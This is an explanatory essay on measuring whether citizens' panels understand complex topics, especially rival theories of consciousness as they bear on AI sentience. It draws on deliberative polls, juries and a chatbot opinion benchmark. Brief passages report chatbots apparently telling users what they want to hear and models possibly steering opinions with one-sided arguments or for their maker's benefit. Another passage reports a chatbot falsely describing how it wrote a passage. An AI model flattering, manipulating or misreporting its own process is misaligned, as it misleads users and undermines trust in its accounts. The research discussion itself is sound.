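It is hard to tell whether the index measures understanding. *Does this democracy work?* (2025) describes a similar problem with thermometers. Chemists need an accurate thermometer to find the temperature of water, but they need to know the water's temperature to check the thermometer. Likewise, nobody can confirm that high scores go with good understanding without another way to tell which panels understood.

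The available comparisons give little support for using the index as a test of knowledge. In Western Australia, two groups considered the regulation of biobanks, which store human tissue for research. The lay group's score rose from 0.21 to 0.50. The other group was made up of people with a stake in the matter, including members of support groups for genetic conditions, and its score fell from 0.33 to 0.27. Veri and Niemeyer presume that such people are better informed than lay citizens and suggest that personal interests narrowed their reasoning. If they are right, the index provides useful information about how a group reasons but can't replace a quiz.

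A more direct test would be to give two similar panels different briefings, one accurate and one containing a plausible error that the organisers corrected before the vote. If both panels' scores rose equally, the index would be measuring only coherence.

### Opinion change as a standard for chatbots

Hewitt and colleagues use opinion change to judge whether chatbots influence people's political views for better or worse, without having to decide which views are correct. Their method, DeliberationBench, takes deliberative polls as the standard. If talking to a chatbot moves people's views in the same direction as a deliberative poll on the same question, they count that in the chatbot's favour.

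Researchers took 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, on subjects including taxes, energy, voting and how human-like chatbots should be. They randomly assigned 4,088 people to talk to one of six AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, which newer models have since replaced. Three quarters of the participants discussed one of the poll topics, and the rest discussed travel. Everyone rated the proposals before and after their conversation.

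Proposals that had gained support in the polls also tended to gain support in the chatbot conversations. The travel group showed no such link, so the link came from discussing the topic, not merely from using a chatbot. But while the spread of opinions and the gap between Democrats and Republicans had both narrowed in the polls, the spread did not shrink among people who talked to a chatbot, and the gap hardly changed. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have given people answers they wanted to hear, though they did not test this.

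The standard depends on two assumptions, which Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt state in their blog post *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* The first is that opinions in deliberative polls change mainly because of new information, reflection and discussion, and the second is that a different random sample of the public would have moved in much the same way. If a slanted briefing had moved the participants in one of the polls, a chatbot that misled its users in the same direction would do well on the benchmark. The researchers acknowledge that a model could move people the "right" way with faulty arguments or by presenting only one side, and they want developers to use the benchmark alongside tests of accuracy and fairness.

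The conversations lasted ten minutes on average, and the participants had no briefing booklet, panel of competing experts or fellow citizens to argue with. If such a short exchange can shift opinions in the same direction as a full deliberative poll, then the direction of a shift is weak evidence of how deeply people have understood the issue. A chatbot and a briefing might pass on the same important fact or the same popular oversimplification.

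Extending the benchmark to AI sentience would require a deliberative poll on the subject and separate evidence that its participants had understood the briefing. The risk of bias would also be greater than usual, because a chatbot's maker has an interest in whether users believe the chatbot can suffer. Hewitt and colleagues are especially wary of cases where a model departs from the polls in a way that benefits the company that made it.

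## What do interviews, recordings and self-ratings add?

Quiz scores and changes of opinion don't show how panelists reached their answers or why they changed their minds. Researchers can find out more by interviewing panelists, recording their discussions or asking them how well they think they understand. An interview can bring out reasoning that a multiple-choice answer doesn't show. A recording captures how people used the briefing before they had a verdict to defend. Self-ratings are cheap and common, but they mostly measure confidence.

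### Asking panelists to explain

A good interview begins with an open question, because any detail in the question can supply part of the answer. "How would you explain to a friend why the scientists disagreed about this chatbot?" reveals very little, whereas "Did you understand that some theories look at the hardware?" reveals the main point and can be answered with a simple yes. The interviewer lets the panelist finish, then asks follow-up questions that add no information, such as "Why would that matter?" or "What would someone on the other side say?"

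The interviewer then describes a case the briefing didn't cover. For example, a company might rewrite its chatbot so that its parts no longer share information but its answers stay the same. A panelist who has understood global workspace theory should say that the theory's supporters would now think the chatbot less likely to be conscious. Someone who ties consciousness to living bodies would have no reason to change their mind. The new case should come last because thinking about it could help a panelist improve the earlier explanation.

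To turn a panelist's words into a measurement, two coders read each transcript separately and use written rules to decide which levels of comprehension it shows: recall, contrast, application or limits. Before they read it, a third person removes any mention of how the panelist voted, because a coder who favours protecting AI may be more forgiving of a muddled answer from someone who agrees.

The next step is to check whether the two coders agree more often than they would by chance. Suppose they read 40 transcripts and agree on 34 of them (85%) about whether the panelist could tell the theories apart. If each coder said yes to 24 transcripts (60%), they would agree on about 52% by chance (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, divides the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance, which here gives (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.69. Researchers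 usually consider that acceptable. But two coders can agree because they apply the same mistaken account of integrated information theory, so scientists from rival camps should check the coding rules.

Interviews have weaknesses that careful coding can't fix. A panelist who already knows the verdict may come up with reasons for it that played no part in the vote. Interviewing panelists before they vote avoids this but, like an early quiz, may prompt them to look up what they couldn't explain. Organisers could interview one random group before the vote and another afterwards, then compare the two.

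Panelists who have spent several days with friendly organisers may also be too polite to admit that they didn't understand the briefing, so the interviewer should be someone who had no part in running the event. Interviews favour people who talk easily. Each one also takes so long that researchers may manage only a few. If 9 of 12 randomly chosen members of a 150-person panel can explain the disagreement, the share in the whole panel could plausibly be anywhere from under half to over 90%.

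The order of interviews matters too. Justice Inspectorates (2014) describes research with court jurors after a trial that ended in March 2005. The researchers asked how the jurors had followed and remembered the evidence, and whether notes, questions, files or talking to one another had helped. Eight jurors first discussed this as a group, and the researchers then interviewed eleven individually, including one the court had discharged before the end. That order is reasonable for finding out what helped a jury, but it would be a poor way to measure each person's comprehension, because a juror could repeat in private what the others had just said.

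### Listening to the discussion

Panelists' questions to experts are a good place to start with a recording, because panelists word them without a list of options. *Involving communities in deliberation* (Roberts and Escobar, 2015) reports on three citizens' juries on wind farms in the Scottish towns of Coldstream, Helensburgh and Aberfeldy. The 47 jurors met on two Saturdays, two or three weeks apart, in the winter of 2013–14. On the first Saturday, each jury questioned five witnesses, of whom two favoured wind farms, two opposed them and one was meant to be neutral. On the second, the jurors deliberated without the witnesses and agreed principles for deciding where wind farms should go.

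In Coldstream, jurors asked whether wind farms would cut carbon emissions by reducing the use of power stations. The witnesses argued without reaching an answer, and a juror noticed this and pressed them on whether emissions would fall overall. In Aberfeldy, jurors asked an opponent of wind power which renewable source would be better and what impact it would have, which shows they understood that the alternatives have costs too.

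Other questions showed the limits of jurors' understanding. Jurors asked how experts could hold such opposing views of the same thing, and where the proof was for either side. They knew that the witnesses disagreed but not why. Roberts and Escobar blame the design of the juries, which gave jurors little help in working out whether a conflict came from different data, assumptions or values. Many jurors were left wondering whom to trust. Jurors on an AI panel who asked the same questions would have reached recall but not contrast.

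A recording can also reveal mistakes that no quiz writer thought to test. Several Scottish jurors rejected wind power because it couldn't supply all of the country's electricity, although wind would be only one source among several. Roberts and Escobar concluded that the juries hadn't grasped the idea of an energy mix. A member of a panel about AI might similarly reject a precaution because nobody has proved that chatbots feel anything, even though the reason for the precaution is that nobody knows whether they do.

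An analyst can check whether errors spread by following each false claim through the transcript, noting who first made it, whether anybody challenged it, who corrected it and whether it came back later. A correction from a fellow panelist shows that at least one person understood the point. If the person who made the mistake later uses the corrected version, that is some evidence that they now understand it too. If several others repeat the false claim and nobody objects, it has probably spread.

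This may have happened in Helensburgh. On the second Saturday, scores on some true-or-false questions about climate change fell, most noticeably there. Roberts and Escobar suspect that jurors had passed on incorrect information. The Helensburgh jurors mostly opposed wind farms and rarely challenged one another, so they were less likely to question an error that suited the group's opinion. They had also swapped accounts of a local wind farm proposal that half of them had never heard of, and an observer noted that the accounts were not necessarily accurate.

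When a jury's scores on a question fall after discussion, the scores alone can't confirm that jurors picked up a false claim from one another. In a jury of 15, one changed answer moves the result for that question by almost seven percentage points, so guessing or forgetting could produce a small fall. A transcript could show whether somebody made the false claim before the scores fell, but it contains little about the beliefs of quiet jurors, who also took the quiz. Researchers need both the scores and the transcript to tell how an error started and how many people came to believe it.

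Corrections by staff need a separate label, because a recording in which staff correct every mistake would show a well-informed discussion without showing that the panelists understood the material. In *Experts and evidence in deliberation*, Roberts, Lightbody and colleagues (2020) describe two "information officers" from the organising team who attended the second Saturday of each Scottish jury. They could refer jurors back to the evidence when a misunderstanding was affecting the discussion, and they sometimes challenged a consensus that had formed too easily. They seem to have helped, though Roberts and colleagues warn that the role gave them considerable influence.

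It can also be hard to tell understanding from deference in recordings. In the Scottish transcripts, jurors tended to accept scientific claims about health and the environment on authority, but combined economic claims with their own experience. Most people can compare an economist's claims with their experience of jobs and bills, but have no comparable experience of how information moves through a chatbot. A panelist who correctly repeats a claim about that may just be trusting the speaker.

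### What two health juries recorded

Extensive records don't necessarily measure comprehension. *Citizens' juries in planning research priorities* (Gooberman-Hill, Horwood and Calnan, 2008) describes a jury of 20 people in Bristol who helped set priorities for local research into health and social care. The jury met 11 times over 16 weeks in 2006. The researchers audio-recorded every session, observed and filmed five, and collected written feedback from 16 jurors at the end.

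Gooberman-Hill and colleagues found that the jurors were engaged and committed, perhaps because they believed they could influence future research. They also describe tension and harmony as important parts of the deliberation. These findings don't show how well the jurors understood the health research they were ranking, because people can be committed to a task and still misread the evidence. A fifth of the jurors also didn't fill in a feedback form, and those who had struggled may have been less inclined to do so. Researchers could test understanding better by using recordings of a jury this long to check whether jurors correctly use an idea from an early session when it becomes relevant weeks later.

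The UK jury on human embryo editing is a closer parallel to a panel on AI sentience, because its members had to combine difficult science with an ethical question. In September 2022, 21 people spent four days considering whether the government should ever consider changing the law to allow embryo editing for serious genetic conditions. All of them had a genetic condition or belonged to an affected family, so they were not a cross-section of the public, and many probably arrived knowing more about genetics than most people do.

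For the *UK Citizens' Jury on Human Embryo Editing Evaluation Report*, Curato, Parry and van Dijk collected short questionnaires each day and a longer one at the end. They also watched the discussions, sat in on the organisers' debriefings and interviewed expert speakers. A film crew set up a "diary room" where jurors could talk about the experience on camera. The evaluation did not include a knowledge test.

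Most jurors said that the speakers had given them enough information and that they understood the jury's purpose. The observers noticed some things that these ratings did not capture. In a debriefing, facilitators reported confusion over the wording of the question, which the project leader addressed the next day. Some jurors also asked whether the phrase "any circumstances" pushed them towards a yes. The organisers replaced the planned yes-or-no vote with a scale from 0 to 10, after discussing whether a simple vote would polarise the group. The jurors may well have understood the purpose by the end, but the questionnaire alone would not have shown that some had been confused earlier, or about what.

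Curato and colleagues noticed that some jurors were more critical of the process in the diary room than in front of the other jurors. Several concerns about inequality came up only in the diary room or in private conversations with facilitators. So a panelist who says nothing at the table may have followed the discussion and objected to it. The observers also saw a few tired jurors fall asleep, which would appear in a transcript only as silence.

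### Do the experts notice?

The experts who brief a panel can misjudge how much its members have learned. Roberts and colleagues interviewed all seven witnesses from the Scottish juries about six months afterwards. Four doubted that the jurors could learn much in the time available, and one thought they hadn't been able to take anything in. Yet the jurors' scores on factual questions about climate change and energy had risen.

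The sceptical witnesses may have expected more of jurors than correct answers to true-or-false questions. One described the material as "pretty advanced", and a juror could do better on a simple quiz without following it. But most of the witnesses left after their own session, so they never saw the jurors use the evidence on the second Saturday. At the embryo-editing jury, where speakers gave talks of seven or eight minutes and then moved from table to table, the experts were much more positive. Sarah Norcross, director of the charity Progress Educational Trust, said the jurors were asking great questions. Birch's good opinion of the dialogues on farm animals is evidence of the same kind. Experts can usefully report what panelists asked, but they can't tell from a few conversations what the whole panel understood.

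### Feeling informed

Panelists tend to leave feeling that they have learned a great deal. According to openDemocracy, Mohammed Alyas, a taxi driver who served on a British jury on nanotechnology, told an audience that the word "nano" had meant nothing to the jurors at first but that they had "unpacked a lot of it" by questioning witnesses. His account is probably sincere, but it includes nothing specific about nanotechnology, so nobody could use it to check what he had understood.

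Many reported knowledge gains are self-rated. Between 2010 and 2018, researchers surveyed 318 members of fifteen Citizens' Initiative Reviews, the American panels that study ballot measures for other voters. The researchers asked panelists whether they had learned enough that week to make an informed decision, and treated the answers as a measure of knowledge gain. The average answer was 4.65 on a scale from 1 ("definitely no") to 5 ("definitely yes").

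The average is so close to the maximum that the question can hardly distinguish a good briefing from a mediocre one. Panelists' ratings averaged 4.83 in five-day reviews and 4.57 in reviews that lasted about three and a half days. The extra time may have helped, but all the five-day reviews took place in Oregon in 2010 and 2012, so something else about those events could explain the difference. Panelists who thought the review had weighed the arguments well were also more likely to say they had learned enough. They may have learned more from good analysis, or people who enjoyed the review may have rated everything highly.

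The word "enough" also causes difficulty, because it depends on how much a person thinks a decision requires. Someone who has discovered how complicated a ballot measure is may feel unready to vote, and could easily give a lower rating than someone who knows less but sees the measure as a simple matter of fairness.

A rating can also stay the same while a person's thinking changes. The Scottish Learning Disabilities Observatory (SLDO) describes a member of a citizens' jury who was "very confident" about listening to different views both before and after the project. In the first interview, the juror said that people facing disagreement should stick to their guns, but in the second, that they should meet halfway. This example concerns attitudes to debate, not scientific knowledge, but a rating of comprehension could miss a change in the same way.

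### The illusion of explanatory depth

People are especially likely to overestimate how well they can explain things. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood how everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets work. Participants then wrote a detailed explanation of how a device works and rated their understanding again. Their ratings fell because many discovered they couldn't supply the steps. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth.

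The illusion was much weaker for facts, procedures and stories. People who can't remember the capital of a country usually know that they can't. But they know what a zip does and looks like, and mistake this for knowing how it works. Similarly, a panelist could remember the phrase "the brain broadcasts information" and feel they understand workspace theory, without being able to say what does the broadcasting or why it would matter.

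Later experiments extended the finding to politics. In 2013, Philip Fernbach and colleagues asked people to explain step by step how certain policies would produce their effects. Participants then rated their own understanding lower, and their opinions became more moderate. When Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio repeated the work in three studies in 2021, self-rated understanding fell again but opinions did not become more moderate. So there is good evidence that explaining a policy reduces overconfidence, but much weaker evidence that it moderates people's opinions.

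These experiments didn't test theories of consciousness, where the effect might be larger or smaller. Rozenblit and Keil found the illusion strongest for things with visible working parts. Theories of consciousness have no such parts, but a briefing with neat box-and-arrow diagrams might create a similar illusion. If organisers asked panelists to explain how a brain produces experience, self-ratings would probably fall sharply, even among neuroscientists, because nobody knows. Asking what a theory claims and what would count against it is a fairer test.

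Organisers who want to use self-ratings could follow these experiments and ask for a rating, then an explanation, then a second rating. A large fall would show that a panelist had been overconfident. A small fall could come from someone who understands the theory or from someone who hasn't noticed that their explanation makes no sense, so a coder would still have to read it.

### Self-ratings against test scores

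The Scottish jurors both rated their own knowledge and answered true-or-false questions at several points. Their self-ratings and their scores on the questions moved in different directions.

| Period | Tested knowledge of climate change | Tested knowledge of energy | Self-rated knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Saturday, with witnesses | Rose | Rose to its highest level | Rose most |
| Two or three weeks at home | Rose by a similar amount | Fell slightly | Fell on every question |
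| Second Saturday, deliberation | Mostly held, but fell on some questions | Did not pass its earlier peak | Rose again |

During the weeks at home, 88% of the jurors looked for more information. Their scores on climate change improved about as much as they had on the first Saturday, yet they rated their knowledge lower than before. Roberts and Escobar suggest that jurors may have taken learning at home less seriously than learning at the event. Reading more may instead have shown them how much they didn't know. Many jurors reported learning more about energy during the break, although their scores on that topic fell slightly.

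Jurors' opinions of the sessions were no better a guide to what they had learned. The Coldstream jury found its first Saturday less informative than the other juries found theirs, but the other juries did not necessarily learn more. Three quarters of all jurors said they had learned a lot from the witnesses who opposed wind power in the second session, compared with roughly 60 to 65% for each of the other witnesses. Those opponents were professors, a group the jurors trusted, and some witnesses spoke with great passion. One Aberfeldy juror said that how information is delivered can influence a decision more than the information itself. A high rating may therefore reflect how much jurors trusted or liked a speaker.

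This comparison had no control group, and the self-ratings covered broad topics while the quiz tested specific statements. The results are also averages, so they can't show whether the jurors who felt best informed got the most answers right. Researchers running a panel on AI sentience could check this by comparing each member's self-rating with that member's quiz score and explanation.

Even with that check, a good briefing may not raise self-ratings. Panelists who arrive certain that chatbots do or don't have feelings may learn that scientists disagree, and honestly report that they understand the subject less well than they had thought. If organisers treated lower self-ratings as a failure, they might replace an accurate briefing with a simpler, more one-sided one that made panelists feel better informed.

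## Can panelists grasp rival theories of consciousness?

Organisers can test whether panelists know what each theory of consciousness claims, what it would imply for a particular machine and what researchers found when they tried to test it. They can't test whether panelists have picked the correct theory, because none is established.

### Why theories are harder than policy facts

Consciousness researchers disagree even about what they are trying to explain, whereas members of a lay panel on crime know what a prison is before the first talk. Ned Block separated phenomenal consciousness, which is how an experience feels, from access consciousness, which is the availability of information for reasoning, speech and action. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige, 2026) objects to treating these as two separate kinds of consciousness, on the grounds that no measurement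 could establish that one occurs without the other. Other researchers rely on the separation. An organiser who starts a briefing by presenting either view as the agreed definition is therefore taking a side in this dispute.

Rival theories may also answer different questions. A workspace theorist might explain why someone hears their phone ring during one conversation and misses it during another, without explaining why the ringing sounds like anything at all. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige point out that critics often fault such theories for not explaining what they were never meant to explain. Panelists could easily make the same mistake if they assume the theories are competing answers to the same question.

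There are also far more theories than a panel could study. According to PsyPost's *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown*, a 2022 review listed 22 theories based on the biology of the brain, and a broader count in 2024 found more than 200. Organisers would have to choose a handful, and panelists might mistake the number of theories on each side of the briefing for the strength of the evidence.

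More experiments may not solve the problem either. A network whose parts send signals back to one another in loops could give the same output for every input as a larger network without loops. Integrated information theorists would assign the two networks different amounts of consciousness. But the networks' behaviour would be identical, including their reports of their own experience, so no test of behaviour could show whether the theorists were right. Philosophers call this the unfolding argument. Some of the theory's defenders reply that other kinds of evidence also count. Panelists wouldn't need to settle that dispute, but knowing about it would help them see why a longer conversation with a chatbot can't decide between the theories.

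### An answer key that rivals can sign

Supporters and critics of a theory can agree about what it claims without agreeing that it is true. For example, supporters of global workspace theory and integrated information theory designed an experiment together. *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) set out the predictions before the results were known. Its co-authors include Stanislas Dehaene, a leading workspace theorist, and Giulio Tononi, who originated integrated information theory. Both camps therefore endorsed the same account of how they differ and agreed what would count as passing or failing.

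The group, the Cogitate Consortium, published its results in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025). The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each shown for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. Researchers who favored neither theory recorded the participants' brain activity with three methods, including electrodes that doctors had already placed inside the skulls of 34 people with epilepsy.

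| Question | Workspace prediction | Integrated information prediction | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the brain carry information about the picture? | The front has a necessary role | The back carries it best, and adding the front doesn't help | Both areas distinguished faces from objects, but only the back clearly showed which way a face pointed |
| What happens while the picture stays in view? | A short burst at the front when it appears and another when it disappears | Activity at the back for as long as it is visible | The front produced the first burst but not the second; some activity at the back lasted, but information about direction faded |
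| Which areas work in step? | The front and areas specialised for the picture, briefly | Areas within the back, throughout | The agreed measure supported neither; a second measure found brief links, closer to the workspace prediction |

The missing second burst was the biggest problem for workspace theory. Of 655 electrodes at the front of the brain, 123 responded when a picture appeared, but the main analysis found none with the predicted pair of bursts. Weak instruments probably don't explain this, because electrodes elsewhere did pick up such pairs. The biggest problem for integrated information theory was the lack of lasting coordination within the back of the brain. That finding is less secure because only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas that mattered most.

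Both camps can accept these as the findings, so an answer key can include them. The camps disagree more about what the findings mean for each theory. Ferrante and colleagues gave both camps space to offer their own interpretations, declined to name a winner and invited readers to weigh the evidence themselves. A quiz can therefore fairly ask whether the researchers found a second burst, but not which theory did better.

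Organisers could extend the key to other theories by checking what supporters of those theories have written. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige did this for 12 accounts of consciousness and ten topics, such as whether an account makes a prediction about activity in the brain's outer layer. For each of the 120 combinations, they recorded whether they found an explicit commitment, one that followed with some interpretation, or none. Working separately, they agreed on 115 of the 120 (a kappa of 0.93). Because they are co-authors, this shows that they applied their rules consistently but doesn't show that outsiders would agree with them.

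A quiz writer can put a theory's explicit commitments straight into the answer key, but should first ask the theory's supporters to confirm anything that needs interpretation. If nobody can find a commitment, "the theory doesn't address this" may be the right answer, and panelists should know that they can give it.

The answer key will also need updating. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, February 2026) sets out plans to test the same two theories in non-human primates and mice. If a citizens' assembly lasts most of a year, one of the answers in the key could be out of date before the vote.

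### Four sample questions

The example questions below cover the four levels of comprehension. No panel has tried them, and supporters of each theory would need to approve the answers before anyone used the questions.

| Level | Question | A good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | According to global workspace theory, what makes a piece of information conscious? | The brain broadcasts it to many specialised systems at once |
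| Contrast | Workspace theorists and most higher-order theorists think software could be conscious. What would a higher-order theorist look for that a workspace theorist wouldn't require? | Whether the program represents itself as being in a particular state, as well as being in it |
| Application | A chatbot says it is in pain. What would a workspace theorist and an integrated information theorist each want to know next? | The first would ask whether some pain-like signal reaches many parts of the program at once. The second would ask how the physical parts of the chips act on one another |
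| Limits | The 2025 experiment tested two theories by recording people's brains as they looked at pictures. What does it leave open about AI? | Whether broadcasting information inside a computer would produce experience, because the experiment tested claims about places and timing in human brains |

The recall question works well as multiple choice if the three wrong options are the central claims of other theories. A wrong answer then shows which theories the panelist has mixed up. If many panelists choose the same wrong option, the briefing probably explained those two theories badly.

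The contrast question uses two theories that both look at the program, so that panelists can't answer it with the easiest distinction. They can memorise "one looks at the program, the other looks at the hardware" and repeat it whenever someone mentions integrated information theory.

In the application question, a panelist who wants to ask the chatbot how bad the pain is is treating its words as testimony. Iulia-Maria Comșa's 2026 paper *AI and Consciousness* (not Schwitzgebel's work of the same title) gives an example of why this is a mistake. A chatbot asked how it wrote a passage may claim to have read it aloud to check the flow.

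A chatbot's denial is no better evidence than its complaint. When asked in March 2026 whether it was conscious, Google's Gemini 3 Flash answered no, and Comșa thinks that answer very probably came from training that steers what the model says about the subject. Organisers could therefore give half the panel a version of the question in which the chatbot says it feels nothing. The good answer is the same in both versions. If panelists question the complaint but accept the denial, they are relying on what they already believed about chatbots.

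The question about limits has several good answers, so coders would need a list of them in advance. Ferrante and colleagues explain that current methods can hardly test the core idea of either theory directly, so they tested each camp's claims about particular brain areas. A theorist could revise those claims and keep the core idea. The core idea is what matters for AI, since computers don't have brain areas. A panelist who concludes that the experiment made conscious software less likely has misunderstood what it tested.

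Another good answer is that the experiment provides almost no evidence about suffering, because the pictures were neither pleasant nor painful. This gap is common in the field. None of the 45 experiments in Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige's main sample used content chosen to be pleasant or unpleasant, and only 6 of 57 did under their loosest rule for including studies. They picked the studies by hand, so these are not figures for the whole field. Still, a panel on sentience should know that scientists have tested theories of consciousness mostly on neutral images.

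### What people believe before a briefing

Surveys differ widely on how many people already think AI is conscious, partly because their questions differ. Comșa cites one in which about 20% of a representative sample of American adults said sentient AI already exists. Zarinah Agnew, research director of CIP, reports that 36.3% of 1,023 people in an international survey had experienced moments when an AI seemed genuinely conscious or understanding. The second question is much easier to answer yes to, because a chatbot can seem understanding to someone who has never thought it was conscious.

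Even experts describe the same survey differently. Comșa writes that most participants in a 2024 American study would attribute "some possibility" of consciousness to AI language models. Peters (2026), in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, says most participants in that study claimed that ChatGPT was conscious. That is a stronger claim than saying it might be, so an organiser who relied on Peters's description could badly misjudge a panel's initial views.

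An organiser can learn more about what to teach from the behaviours that people find convincing. In Agnew's survey, 58.3% said that asking spontaneous questions would be somewhat or very convincing evidence of consciousness in an AI, and 54.3% said the same of learning and adapting over time, compared with 36.5% for statements of empathy. Many people therefore already discount a chatbot's emotional language, which is a good start, but they rely on other behaviour instead. Such behaviour is not enough to establish consciousness under any of the four theories. A briefing would have to shift panelists' attention from what a system does to how it works inside or what it is made of.

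Someone who answers yes to "Is this chatbot conscious?" may not be expressing a belief. Peters distinguishes ten attitudes that could lead to the same answer. People may say what they think the interviewer expects, show loyalty to an online community, or play along because it makes the conversation more fun. Others may treat the chatbot as conscious to be on the safe side, without judging that it is.

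Changes over a weekend are hard to interpret because some panelists who call a chatbot conscious may only be playing along. If 40 of 100 panelists call it conscious before the briefing and 25 do so afterwards, part of the drop may come from people who stopped pretending, not people who changed their minds. Peters suggests checking whether people reason from the claim and whether they keep it when they meet contrary evidence. An organiser could ask panelists what discovery would change their minds and whether deleting the chatbot would harm it. Someone who was only pretending will probably say that deleting it would do no harm.

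Some direct evidence of how well lay people handle the concept of consciousness comes from research on human brain organoids, small clusters of brain tissue grown from stem cells. *Human brain organoids and stakeholders' attitudes* (Inarimori, Kataoka and colleagues, 2026) reviews 13 studies of what people think about them. In one, researchers asked English speakers to imagine conscious organoids, and roughly a quarter failed questions that checked whether they had understood the scenario. Inarimori and colleagues also suspect that lay people confuse consciousness with other things, such as nerve cell activity.

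A failure rate of one in four is worrying for such a short task, but those participants had only a written scenario, whereas a confused panelist could ask for clarification. The same review also points to a problem that asking questions would be less likely to fix. In one study, people's moral judgements depended on whether the organoid might feel pain or see, but in another, support for the research did not depend on how conscious the organoids were supposed to be. People may respond more to the particular description they are given than to any settled idea of consciousness.

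### Can teaching dislodge a misconception?

Some panelists will arrive with firm beliefs that a briefing has to correct. *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (Corbett and Tangen, 2025) tested two ways of correcting popular myths about psychology, such as the idea that people use only 10% of their brains. Each of the 375 participants rated 16 such statements from 0 to 100 for how true they were, then explained why they believed the one they had rated highest. Some then had a three-round conversation with an AI model, which argued against their particular reasons. Others read a textbook-style passage on the same myth. A control group chatted with the AI about something else, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

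| Average belief in the strongest myth | Before | Straight after | 10 days later | 2 months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation about the myth | 91 | 52 | 50 | 57 |
| Textbook passage | 93 | 62 | 64 | 66 |
| Unrelated conversation | 89 | 85 | 78 | 75 |

These averages cover the people who answered all four times. Over two months, belief fell by 34 points in the conversation group and by 14 points in the control group, which received no teaching. The control group's ratings may have fallen because the researchers had picked each person's highest rating, and unusually high ratings tend to come down when people answer again. After adjusting for where people started, Corbett and Tangen put the lasting effect at about 20 points for the conversation and 12 for the passage. By then, the difference between the two methods was small enough to be due to chance.

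A few minutes of teaching can weaken a firm belief for at least two months, which is longer than most citizens' juries last, but it rarely removes the belief altogether. On average, people who had talked through the myth still rated it slightly more likely to be true than false.

The effect was also limited to the myth that people had discussed. Belief in the other 15 myths barely changed, and changed no more in the two teaching groups than in the control group. A panel would therefore need to address "it says it's in pain, so it probably is" and "it's only code, so it can't be" separately. Correcting one might not change belief in the other, and a briefing that corrected only one would be slanted.

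Psychology myths are easier to correct than beliefs about conscious AI, because researchers know that the myths are false. The briefing on AI could show panelists only that they are more certain than the evidence allows. A chatbot would also be an awkward tutor, since its developers shape what it says about its own consciousness. Panelists' confidence after talking to it could mislead organisers too. People who discussed their myth with the AI were more confident that they could explain the topic than those who had read the passage (76 against 63 out of 100), but two months later their beliefs were not reliably more accurate.

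### The nearest panels: organoids in three countries

The organoid workshops run by HYBRIDA, an EU-funded research project, came closer in subject to AI sentience than any other event covered here. *Public attitudes, understandings and perspectives on organoid research* (Ravn, Sørensen and colleagues, 2022) describes one-day workshops held in Italy, Greece and Denmark in November 2021. The 51 participants discussed organoids of all kinds and the possibility that brain organoids might one day be conscious. Only 20 came as members of the general public. The rest were patients, cell donors, members of civil society organisations or people from vulnerable groups, so the workshops were not strictly panels.

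Participants received three short texts a week beforehand. On the day, they heard two expert talks, questioned the speakers and discussed what organoids are. They then considered a fictional case in which a scientist grows brain organoids to study Alzheimer's disease. According to the scenario, today's organoids are too primitive to feel pleasure or pain, but future ones might not be. Participants were asked how to weigh a patient's interests against the possible suffering of a very simple form of life. A panel on AI could use a similar dilemma.

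The organisers asked participants the same four questions in the morning and the afternoon: which words best described an organoid, how they felt about organoids, who owns them and what kind of consent donors should give. The number who chose "research tool" rose from 22 to 33, and the number who said they had worries rose from 8 to 14. None of the questions tested knowledge of organoids or consciousness.

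The nearest thing to a measure of learning was the fall in "don't know" and blank answers, from 36 to 11 across the four questions. Ravn, Sørensen and colleagues (2023), in *Public perceptions and expectations*, take this as a sign that participants' opinions were increasingly informed. They may be right, but a day of discussion could also make people more willing to give opinions on things they know little about. More than half of the fall came from the question "Who owns the organoids?", which participants could read as a question about either law or fairness. On consciousness, fewer "don't know" answers might even be a bad sign, because admitting uncertainty is often correct.

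The workshops do show that the choice of material can strongly affect a group. In Denmark, an expert showed videos of a brain organoid contracting in response to light and of a bowel organoid moving. Afterwards, 14 of the 20 Danish participants called organoids living organisms, up from 10, and 9 had worries, up from 4. In Italy and Greece, fewer people called organoids living organisms by the end of the day. Ravn and colleagues link the Danish worries to the videos, although a church representative there had also argued that organoids are alive. Moving in response to light doesn't show that something has experiences. A recording of a chatbot begging its user not to switch it off might affect a panel similarly, and would be equally weak evidence of experience.

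Participants' comments are a better guide to what they grasped. One Danish participant reasoned that an organoid is "something living, and thereby something human", which confuses being alive with being human, a distinction the panel needed to make. In Greece, participants pointed out that researchers have no agreed definition or measure of consciousness, even though neither of their expert talks was specifically about organoids. At least some lay people can therefore identify a specific gap in the science after a single day, but nobody recorded how many of the others understood the point.

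### What two or three weekends could achieve

Most panelists could probably learn to recall three or four theories in two or three weekends. Panels' gains on other subjects support this, and each theory's central claim fits into a sentence or two. The main uncertainty is how much panelists would forget between the talks and the vote.

Most panelists could probably also learn to contrast the theories, but only if the briefing teaches this directly. The Scottish jurors spent two Saturdays on wind farms and still wondered how experts could disagree so completely, because hardly anyone had helped them find the source of the disagreement. That source may be easier to explain for consciousness. Workspace theorists and integrated information theorists can accept the same description of a chatbot and disagree about which part of it matters, whereas the wind farm witnesses also disagreed about the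 facts.

It is much less certain that panelists could apply the theories to new cases. Corbett and Tangen's participants did not become more sceptical of other myths, which suggests that people don't automatically apply what they learn from one case to the next. But those myths had little to do with one another, while a panelist who applies workspace theory first to a chatbot and then to a robot is using the same idea twice. Practice applying a theory to several machines would probably help. A reasonable guess is that many panelists could handle a simple new case, such as the chatbot in pain, and that far fewer could handle one in which one feature of a machine is evidence for consciousness and another is evidence against it.

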